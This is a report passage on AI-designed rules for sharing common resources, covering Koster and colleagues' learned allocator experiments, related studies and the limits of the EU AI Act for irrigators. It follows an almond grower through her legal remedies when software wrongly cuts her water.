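In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. Players under the learned allocator earned about 150 per cent more in total than those under the proportional rule, which did best of the three simple rules. The table also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same.

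| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | Games in which all four players were still active | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | About 36% | Just over 0.2 |

The low inequality under the equal and mixed rules is not much of a success, because most of those groups ruined the pool and everyone earned little. The learned allocator's advantage is clearest in total earnings. All four players stayed in for about 14 of its 40 games, compared with 12 under the mixed rule, and the average number of active players did not differ significantly between the two. The pool still ran out in about a third of the learned allocator's games.

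Forty rounds may be too few for players to learn how to exploit an allocator. In a later experiment, 80 groups each played three games in a row, half under an improved version of the learned allocator and half under the proportional rule. The researchers told the groups under the proportional rule that the field would last forever if everyone kept 29 per cent. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the learned allocator and fell under the proportional rule.

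### Short exclusions and a simpler rule

The allocator divided the flowers fairly equally when the pool was large. When the pool was low, it favoured players who had returned a lot and often gave nothing to those who had returned little. These exclusions typically lasted only one to five rounds, after which the allocator made the excluded player a generous offer. Many players responded by returning more.

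Koster and colleagues imitated this behaviour with a rule they could explain to players. It uses the same formula as before, but w now depends on the pool:

w = (pool / 200)^22

The researchers tried many exponents on the simulated players and chose the one that produced the highest earnings. This exponent is so high that the rule is almost proportional unless the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing in the last round gets 50 flowers if the pool is at 200, about 15 if it is at 190, and about 4 if it is at 180. Below roughly 169, he gets less than one flower and is effectively out of the game, because players can only return whole flowers.

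In a second experiment, with 40 groups under each rule, the simple rule and the learned allocator both produced higher earnings than the proportional rule, and the simple rule produced the least inequality. The researchers then retrained the allocator on 990 games and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned somewhat more in total under the retrained allocator, but their earnings were less equal. The simple rule, a one-line formula, therefore did nearly as well as the neural network, although the researchers might not have found it without studying the network first.

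### Exclusion and graduated sanctions

The allocator's penalties were short and reversible, which made them somewhat lenient, like Ostrom's graduated sanctions. But a player could lose everything for several rounds after a first offence, with no warning. The severity also depended heavily on the state of the pool, so the same behaviour was punished more harshly when the pool was low.

The simple rule is even further from Ostrom's principle. It depends only on the last round, so it treats a first offence and a tenth alike. An excluded player can do nothing to get back in, because his return depends on how much the others put back. In the example where the pool fell to 151.2, the other three players get about 50 flowers each. If each returns 36, the pool stays at 151.2 and the fourth player stays out. If each returns 48, the pool fills up and he gets 50 flowers again. By contrast, a farmer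 who loses a turn at the canal can usually make amends by paying a fine or clearing silt.

A player could also take advantage of being let back in. If the others refill the field after one round of exclusion, he can keep 50 flowers every second round, an average of 25 per round, while a player who returns 36 each time earns 14. With two rounds of exclusion he still averages almost 17. Exclusion has to last at least three rounds to make this unprofitable, because his average then falls to 12.5 or less. A penalty that rose with each offence would solve the problem without being harsh to someone who made one mistake.

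Graduated sanctions might not have worked better in the game. Koster and colleagues did not test them, and the evidence for them in Cox and colleagues' review of 77 cases was only moderate.

### Votes and ratings

The method began with *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), which tried to find a rule that people would vote for. In each group of four, one player received 10 coins a round and the other three received between 2 and 10 each. The players decided each round how much of their money to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a referee divided it among them. Each group played ten rounds under one referee and ten under another, then voted on which to play with again.

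The researchers trained a program to win these votes. It learned to reward players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, so someone who gave 2 of 2 coins did better relative to their means than someone who gave 5 of 10. It returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half. The table shows the program's share of the vote against four rivals.

| Rival referee | Votes for the AI's rule |
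|---|---|
| Divides the fund equally | 66.2% |
| Returns to each player 1.6 times what they put in | 60.8% |
| Pays by the fraction contributed, with no minimum | 54.5% |
| Trained human players | 62.4% |

The third rival did nearly as well as the AI's rule overall, and the AI's rule had no reliable lead over it where starting wealth was most unequal. The human referees had about an hour's training and an incentive of £2 for each vote they won. They responded less than the AI did to what players contributed.

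Winning a vote gives a rule a different kind of legitimacy from being written by the people it governs. The players chose between two referees the researchers supplied and could not propose a third. The researchers acknowledge that a program that maximises votes may also neglect a minority. They present the method as a way of finding policies for people to consider, and explicitly reject government by AI.

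In 2025 the team trained the allocator to maximise total earnings instead of votes, but still asked players to rate the manager afterwards. They found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand than the learned allocator, and said they would rather play with the simple rule again, even though the learned allocator had produced higher earnings. A water agency that judged a program by the total harvest could therefore choose one that users like less.

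The comparison was biased towards the simple rule, however, because players under it read an explanation of how the manager would respond to a full or empty field, while players under the learned allocator read only that the manager wanted everyone to earn as much as possible. The learned allocator's lower ratings may reflect the missing explanation, the greater inequality or both. Giving some players under the simple rule the vaguer message would help separate these causes.

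These votes and ratings also measure whether players accepted a rule, not whether they accepted an AI in charge. Players in 2022 did not know which referee was a program, and those in 2025 knew the allocator only as "the manager". Koster and colleagues suggest in the 2022 paper that some players might have preferred a human if they had known. They also cite evidence that people often trust AI with tasks that seem too complex for humans. An AI that shares out canal water could meet either reaction, since the hydraulics are complicated but farmers have strong views on who deserves water.

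### Suggested amounts

Software can influence how much people take without controlling it. An ordering app might fill in a suggested amount of water, for example, and let the farmer change it. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested such defaults on 412 people in groups of four, with no AI involved. Each person took between 1 and 30 tokens from a pool that refilled every round. A token's value fell as the group took more:

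earnings = own tokens × (2.3 − 0.025 × group's tokens)

If all four players take 11 tokens, each earns 11 × 1.2 = 13.2. If one takes 23 while the rest take 11, that player earns 20.7 and the others earn 9.9 each. If all four take 23, nobody earns anything. For the first five rounds, some groups saw a default of 11 already filled in, some saw 23, and some saw a blank. All groups then chose without a default for five more rounds.

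| Amount filled in | Average taken, first five rounds | Average taken, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| None | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| 23 | 18.8 | 16.9 |

The high default raised extraction while it was on the screen. The low default affected extraction only in the first few rounds, and neither had a significant effect after it was removed. If everyone took the average amount taken in the first five rounds under their condition, each person would earn about 11.3 a round with no default, 11.9 with the low one and 7.9 with the high one. A careless default could therefore do much more harm than a careful one does good. This may be partly because the high default (23) is further than the low one (11) from what people would have taken anyway.

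The high default mainly affected people who had been cooperative in an earlier test of how they divided money with a stranger. They may have read it as a sign of what was normal. Selfish people took less under the low default, but only briefly. An agency that wants a lasting reduction will probably need more than a suggested amount. Montero-Porras and colleagues cite an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work in general after allowing for unpublished studies.

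### A simulated network

Many water users share more than one resource, such as a canal with some neighbours and a well with others. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied overlapping pools of this kind entirely in simulation, using 50 programmed individuals who tend to copy better-off neighbours.

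Each individual belongs to its own pool and those of its neighbours. To contribute, it needs at least one unit for each pool, so an individual with four neighbours needs five units. When the pools were divided equally, hardly anyone kept contributing. When shares were proportional to contributions, about half kept contributing, but the rest became too poor to contribute again, and the Gini coefficient reached about 0.65. A learned allocator raised cooperation to nearly 100 per cent over 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3 on networks where a few individuals had many neighbours.

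The researchers then extracted a simpler rule from this allocator. In pools centred on individuals with few neighbours, the rule sometimes leaves more of the pool with the individual at the centre. In pools centred on those with a moderate number, it mostly divides resources according to contribution. In pools centred on the best-connected individuals, it divides resources more equally when they are plentiful. Over 20,000 steps on new networks, the simpler rule worked more reliably than the original neural network, whose performance declined on some of the new networks.

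The simulation and the human games produced different rules for sharing under scarcity. Koster and colleagues' simple rule allocates almost entirely by contribution when the pool is low. On networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, Oin and colleagues' allocator gave equal sharing a weight of about 40 per cent in the poorest groups and less than 5 per cent in slightly richer ones. Koster and colleagues measure scarcity by the size of the pool, while Oin and colleagues measure it by what members own. Poverty is also harder to escape in the simulation. An individual below the minimum can't contribute until it has received enough from the pools to reach that level, whereas an excluded player in the flower game can start again as soon as the manager offers some flowers.

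Water users can be in either position. A farmer who misses one watering of a hardy crop may recover, so a short exclusion could be tolerable. A farmer whose orchard dies can't pay next year's fees, so the group would lose a contributor under a strict rule.

The simulation does not independently confirm the human results. Training the allocator from scratch failed in all eight attempts, but training succeeded in seven of eight when the allocator could first imitate a set of existing rules, including one that Koster and colleagues had devised.

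### Ostrom's principles as software

Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues started from Ostrom's design principles instead of searching for a rule. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis translated the first six principles into a formal logic that describes how actions change a situation, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. A computer can run the result directly as a rule-based program, which does not learn from data.

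The logic separates what a member can physically do, what it may do, and what its role gives it the power to do. For example, a member might be able to take 6 units from a reservoir but have permission to take only 4. A penalty counts only if the member chosen as head announces it. With an automatic gate, members can take only the water they are allowed to take, but the program still needs rules about who may set the gate.

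Members can also change the rules, which have three levels. The lowest level covers everyday taking and monitoring, the middle level covers how those everyday rules are chosen, and the top level covers who may choose. Lower-level rules are easier to change, so members can alter this week's shares without revisiting who has a vote. This is close to the "constitutional layer" that Frey and colleagues recommend.

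The researchers tested the program on simulated members, some of whom broke the rules. As they added more of the principles, the resource and the group lasted longer, and more members stayed. They conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for such electronic institutions to endure. That conclusion applies to software whose behaviour they programmed. The link between the principles and success was less consistent among the real groups in Cox and colleagues' review.

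*The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources*, by Pitt and Diaconescu, extends the proposal to people. Members would decide who belongs, how to share the resource and what the penalties are. The software would keep the membership list, check compliance, apply the penalties and show everyone how fair the results are. One of their examples is a group of homes that pool solar and wind power and agree to cut their use together before demand causes a blackout.

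Members may disagree about what is fair, so Pitt and Diaconescu describe a way of combining several standards, such as need, effort and equality. Each standard produces a ranking of the members, who vote on how much weight each standard gets. Suppose there are three households, Ana, Ben and Carla, and first place in a ranking earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The order is Ana, Ben, Carla by need and Ben, Carla, Ana by effort. If need has 80 per cent of the weight and effort 20 per cent, Ana scores 1.6 and Ben 1.2, so Ana comes first. If the two count equally, Ben scores 1.5 and Ana 1, so Ben comes first.

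In simulations, this method often produced very unequal shares at any one moment but fair ones over time. It was also fairer than rationing, random assignment or a strict queue. However, a crop may fail before the shares even out. Pitt and Diaconescu acknowledge that people may also prefer a stable, somewhat unfair arrangement to a fairer one that keeps changing. They leave open how the software would handle large groups, or people who belong to several communities with different ideas of fairness.

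The two principles missing from the tested program are the state's recognition of users' right to organise and the nesting of groups in layers. Code could probably represent the layers, but it can't stop a ministry from overruling the members, so recognition would still have to come from law or a political agreement.

### From anonymous players to water users

Koster and colleagues studied people who could not talk, punish each other or change the rules, because they wanted to know whether an allocator could sustain cooperation where such self-government is unavailable. We can therefore infer little from their results about whether an AI would improve on farmers who can meet. Talking alone raised returns in Ostrom's laboratory experiments, so an AI allocator on a canal should be compared with farmers who hold meetings, a comparison the flower game did not include.

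The flower game also makes allocation easier than it is on most rivers and aquifers:

- The manager knows exactly what each player returned. Even in La Mancha Oriental, the satellites estimate what crops should need, which may differ from what farmers pump.
- Players can't take more than the manager offers. A farmer whom an allocator shuts out might open a gate at night or drill a well.
- The pool grows in proportion to what players return. Water left in an aquifer does not multiply, and recharge depends mainly on rain. The game is closer to a fishery, or to a canal whose upkeep depends on members' fees.
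- All four players have the same needs. The program had no way to recognise a player who kept more because of bad luck.

The stakes differ even more. In the flower game, a player who would have kept 14 flowers a round loses about 56 pence by missing five rounds. Near Valencia, a field normally gets water every week or two in the dry season, so missing five turns could mean five to ten weeks without irrigation. People may accept a harsh rule calmly when it costs them so little money.

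Farmers would also have more time and reason to manipulate the program. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review from much the same team, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that a learned rule is not guaranteed to withstand strategic users. People might change their behaviour to influence the rule if they know it will be trained on what they do. They also point out that votes from online players leave out deliberation, institutions and elected leaders, and that social policies gain legitimacy when people can understand them.

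Training data would be another obstacle. The first simulated players learned from 537 games, most of which lasted 40 rounds. A canal group that sets its allocations once a year would take 40 years to complete a 40-round game. Its managers could use data from the online players, but those players came only from Britain and the United States, and Koster and colleagues recorded nothing about their age, gender or other characteristics.

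The results should carry over best to large groups of strangers whose use a company already measures, such as the members of a thermostat programme. Even then, the company would have to limit exclusion, because losing all cooling in a heatwave is far worse than losing flowers.

A trial with irrigators could supply the missing comparison. Researchers could invite groups that share a canal to play for meaningful sums and randomly assign each group to the learned allocator, to a rule its members agree on by talking, or to the allocator's simple rule with the right to amend it by vote. If groups that can amend the rule earn as much as those under the learned allocator and quarrel less, there would be little reason to deny them the choice. If the learned allocator does much better, the groups could see the size of the gain before deciding whether to use it.

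## The EU AI Act: what water and energy users can demand

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, would probably do little for farmers if a European canal operator handed its allocations to a learning program like the one in the flower game. The Act imposes strict duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but a program that only shares out irrigation water probably isn't high-risk. Even where AI in water or energy supply is high-risk, its operators don't have to assess its effect on people's rights or explain its decisions to the people affected. An irrigator can get more from data protection law and an ordinary appeal.

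### When water and energy software is high-risk

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Minqin's card meters follow a fixed rule, so the Act would almost certainly not cover them. It may cover an optimiser, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists systems "based on search and optimisation" among its types of AI.

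An AI system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 of that list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. (AI in some regulated products is also high-risk, under separate rules.)

Under the 2026 definition, a component is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency and automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

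Suppose one program divides a canal's water among 200 farms, and another opens a spillway when a storm threatens to make the canal flood a village. The spillway program is clearly a safety component. The sharing program exists to use water efficiently, and if it fails, some farms get too little. That could kill an orchard, and the definition does mention property. But the clause that brings dangerous optimisation tools back into the definition mentions only health and safety, so a farmer whose trees died would have a weak case. Her case would be stronger if a fault in the sharing program could also flood the village.

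The European Commission is preparing guidance on these questions. The guidance will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a program that predicts sewage overflows that would affect drinking water. A program that forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk. Some of the examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check, and the same program could easily do both.

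The example closest to an allocation program is a traffic-light system that gives some road users priority over others. The Commission treats it as high-risk because a malfunction could cause collisions or delay ambulances, but does not mention the drivers who have to wait longer.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the draft guidelines also require the operator to be a "critical entity", meaning one that a government has designated under an EU directive on essential services. The directive's sectors include drinking water, waste water, energy and food, but not irrigation. Point 2 itself does not mention designation, so a court might read it more broadly.

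The narrow scope seems deliberate. While the law was still a proposal, members of the European Parliament worked to separate the systems that manage infrastructure from its safety components, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*.

### Duties on builders and operators

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and the deployer, the body that uses it. If a drinking-water supplier uses the spillway program, the supplier is the deployer. Throughout the program's life, the provider must identify foreseeable dangers, such as a level sensor that fails in a storm, then reduce them and test the result.

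The program must also record events automatically, and the supplier must keep these logs for at least six months. An investigator could use them to work out why a gate opened at three in the morning. But if a dispute about an event in July reaches court the following spring, the supplier may already have deleted the logs.

The provider has to design the program so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The water or energy supplier using it must assign this oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. For example, someone on duty would have to know how to open a gate that the program controls.

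A high-risk system's accuracy must be "appropriate" to its purpose, and the provider has to state it in the instructions, but the Act doesn't set a figure. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management.

All these duties protect water users indirectly. Regulators can demand the logs and the risk assessment, but the Act gives a farmer no right to see them.

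### Later starting dates

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The 2026 amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. If an operator starts using a system before December 2027, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. The provider can also keep selling the same unchanged model without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

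The right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little effect before then.

### The exceptions in Articles 27 and 86

Before first using most high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how the systems could affect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm those people could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. They then send the results to the national authority. Article 27 exempts the infrastructure systems in point 2 from this assessment.

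Such an assessment might have helped in northern Victoria, where farms with badly placed outlets depended on bailiffs to raise the water level by hand. An operator that had to list the people at risk before automating the channel might have noticed these farms, though it might still have missed them because Article 27 doesn't require anyone to ask the users.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right does not cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III.

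Article 86 therefore doesn't help a water user. It covers only high-risk systems, and its exception applies if the sharing program is high-risk as a safety component.

The European Commission's *Article 49* page shows a further exception, under which providers register infrastructure systems nationally rather than in the EU's database. Article 26(11), as reproduced by activeMind.legal, still requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, with no exception for infrastructure.

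The exceptions depend on what the program does, so they don't cover every program an energy company uses. Credit scoring is a separate item in Annex III, partly because a bad score can prevent someone from getting electricity. If a supplier rejects a customer because of an AI credit score, the customer could therefore demand an explanation, but a farmer whose water an AI cuts off could not.

### An almond grower whose valve closes

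Suppose a woman grows almonds on 12 hectares in Spain and belongs to an irrigation community. Her allocation for the season is 48,000 cubic metres, and her meter shows she has used 43,000. In July a machine-learning program estimates from satellite images that she has used 49,000, because it counted weeds between the rows as well-watered trees. The program then closes her valve. Without water, the trees will suffer lasting damage in about ten days.

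The table shows what she can demand, assuming that she farms in her own name.

| Demand | From whom | Legal basis | Time for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the cut by a person | Irrigation community | Data protection law | One month, or up to three |
| Her own data and an account of how the program used it | Irrigation community | Data protection law | One month, or up to three |
| Water records for her canal | River basin authority | Environmental information law | One month, or up to two |
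| Reversal of the cut | River basin authority, then a court | Spanish administrative law | Three months for the authority |
| Investigation of a breach of the AI Act | National market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 85 | No fixed time |
| Rights assessment or explanation under the AI Act | Nobody | Exceptions in Articles 27 and 86 | None |

Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The grower could argue that the program is high-risk and that the provider has ignored its duties, but even if the authority agreed, that would not by itself reopen her valve.

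Data protection law helps her more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Her meter readings and the images of her fields are personal data, and losing an orchard is surely significant. The community may still automate the decision if a contract requires it, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. If the community relies on a contract or her consent, she can insist that a person review the decision and hear her side. If it relies on a law, the safeguards in that law apply.

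She can also ask how the program reached its result. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people in her position must receive an understandable account of which data were used and how, and that a complex formula is not enough. The almond grower would need to be told that the greenness of her rows had raised her total, so that she could photograph the weeds as evidence.

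The GDPR does not protect a farm that is a company. Its restriction on automated decisions may not apply if a member of staff considers each case before closing the valve, but merely approving the program's list may not be enough to avoid the restriction. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

If a European electricity company locked households' thermostats, as Xcel did in Colorado, a few hours in a hot home might not count as a significant effect, except perhaps for someone who is ill. But EU electricity law lets households take complaints to an ombudsman or a similar independent body, which is cheaper than going to court.

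### Appeals and river basin plans

Spanish irrigation communities are public bodies, so the almond grower can appeal to the river basin authority within a month and go to court if she loses. She can show her meter readings and challenge the satellite estimate, which must meet the Supreme Court's requirements for such evidence. As in Nevada's lawsuit over the Colorado, whoever hears her case can overturn the decision.

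Spanish law also requires a public administration that makes fully automated decisions to specify in advance which body supervises the software and which one answers for it in an appeal. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, had requested the code.

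All of these remedies are slow. The grower can ask the basin authority to suspend the cut while it considers her appeal, and if it hasn't answered within a month, the suspension takes effect automatically. By then her trees will have been suffering damage for almost three weeks. Farmers in Senyera can telephone an operator who can open the valve by hand, and that would probably help her more than any of the rights in the table.

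The Water Framework Directive, the EU's main water law, gives her some influence over future rules. Governments must encourage all interested parties to help prepare river basin plans, which are renewed every six years. They must publish a draft at least a year before each plan begins and allow six months for written comments. Anyone can ask for the background documents. The current plans run until 2027, so drafts of the next ones are due around the end of 2026.

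A farmer could object in her comments to a proposed pumping limit or ask how the authority estimates crop needs. The authority must invite comments but need not follow them, much as with the Bureau of Reclamation's consultations on the Colorado. A basin plan also sets goals and measures for a whole river system, so it is unlikely to settle how one community's program treats weeds.

### Are the exceptions justified?

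Security is a serious reason to keep some information from the public. If a grid operator explained exactly which readings make its program disconnect a district, an attacker would know which ones to falsify. But Article 86 requires an explanation of only the main elements of a decision. Telling the almond grower that the program had counted her weeds would not help anyone attack the canal. Article 86 also lets national and EU law restrict explanations where there is good reason, so the legislators could have protected sensitive details without excluding every infrastructure system.

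The Act takes that narrower approach with the police. Articles 27 and 86 contain no general exception for AI used in law enforcement or border control, and the Act places such systems in a non-public section of the EU database. It is hard to see why AI that manages a canal would need more secrecy than AI used by the police.

Speed is a weaker argument. A grid operator may have only minutes to prevent a blackout, but assessing the system before first using it and explaining a decision afterwards would not delay the operator's response.

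Supporters of the exceptions can also point out that water and energy already have their own regulators. This argument is fairly persuasive for household electricity, where customers can complain to an independent body, but less so for irrigation, where the operator may be a small association and the main remedy is a slow appeal.

Article 86 covers only decisions that significantly affect a person. Even without the exception, it wouldn't require anyone to explain every pressure sensor reading to thousands of households, which would be pointless. The exception therefore matters only when somebody has such a decision to question.

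The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must always be able to get a meaningful explanation of AI decisions that affect them individually. Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium) says in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) that people often need such an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

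AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may add little in practice to the equivalent right in the GDPR. If so, a farmer loses little through the exception when a program closes her valve by itself. She loses more when an employee decides to close it on the program's advice, because Article 86 would otherwise cover that case and the GDPR may not.

### What the law leaves to the irrigators

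The table compares these laws with Ostrom's eight principles.

| Principle | What EU law provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Registers of water abstractions | Who may join a canal group |
| Fit with local conditions | Data suited to the local setting, for high-risk AI | Whether the sharing rule suits the farms |
| Collective choice | Comments on river basin plans | A vote on the rule or the program's objective |
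| User monitoring | Access to one's own data | Whether the monitors answer to the users |
| Graduated sanctions | No scale of penalties for water users | Warnings and first penalties |
| Dispute settlement | Complaints and court review | A hearing within days |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Nothing specific to irrigators | Their legal status, which Spanish law grants |
| Nested layers | Planning for whole river basins | How canal groups share power with the authority |

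The law helps most with dispute settlement, though its remedies are slower and more expensive than Ostrom's principle requires. It does least for collective choice, because even if the almond grower wins her appeal, she gains no vote on how the program will treat her next summer.

An irrigation community can fill many of these gaps when it buys the software. McCann FitzGerald notes that critical entities can write the high-risk requirements into their procurement documents, and an irrigation community can do the same. Its contract could require the company to keep logs for two years and explain any cut in water within a day. Its bylaws could let an elected farmer reopen a valve until the irrigation jury has heard the case, although at the Acequia Real changing the bylaws proved harder than installing the drip system.
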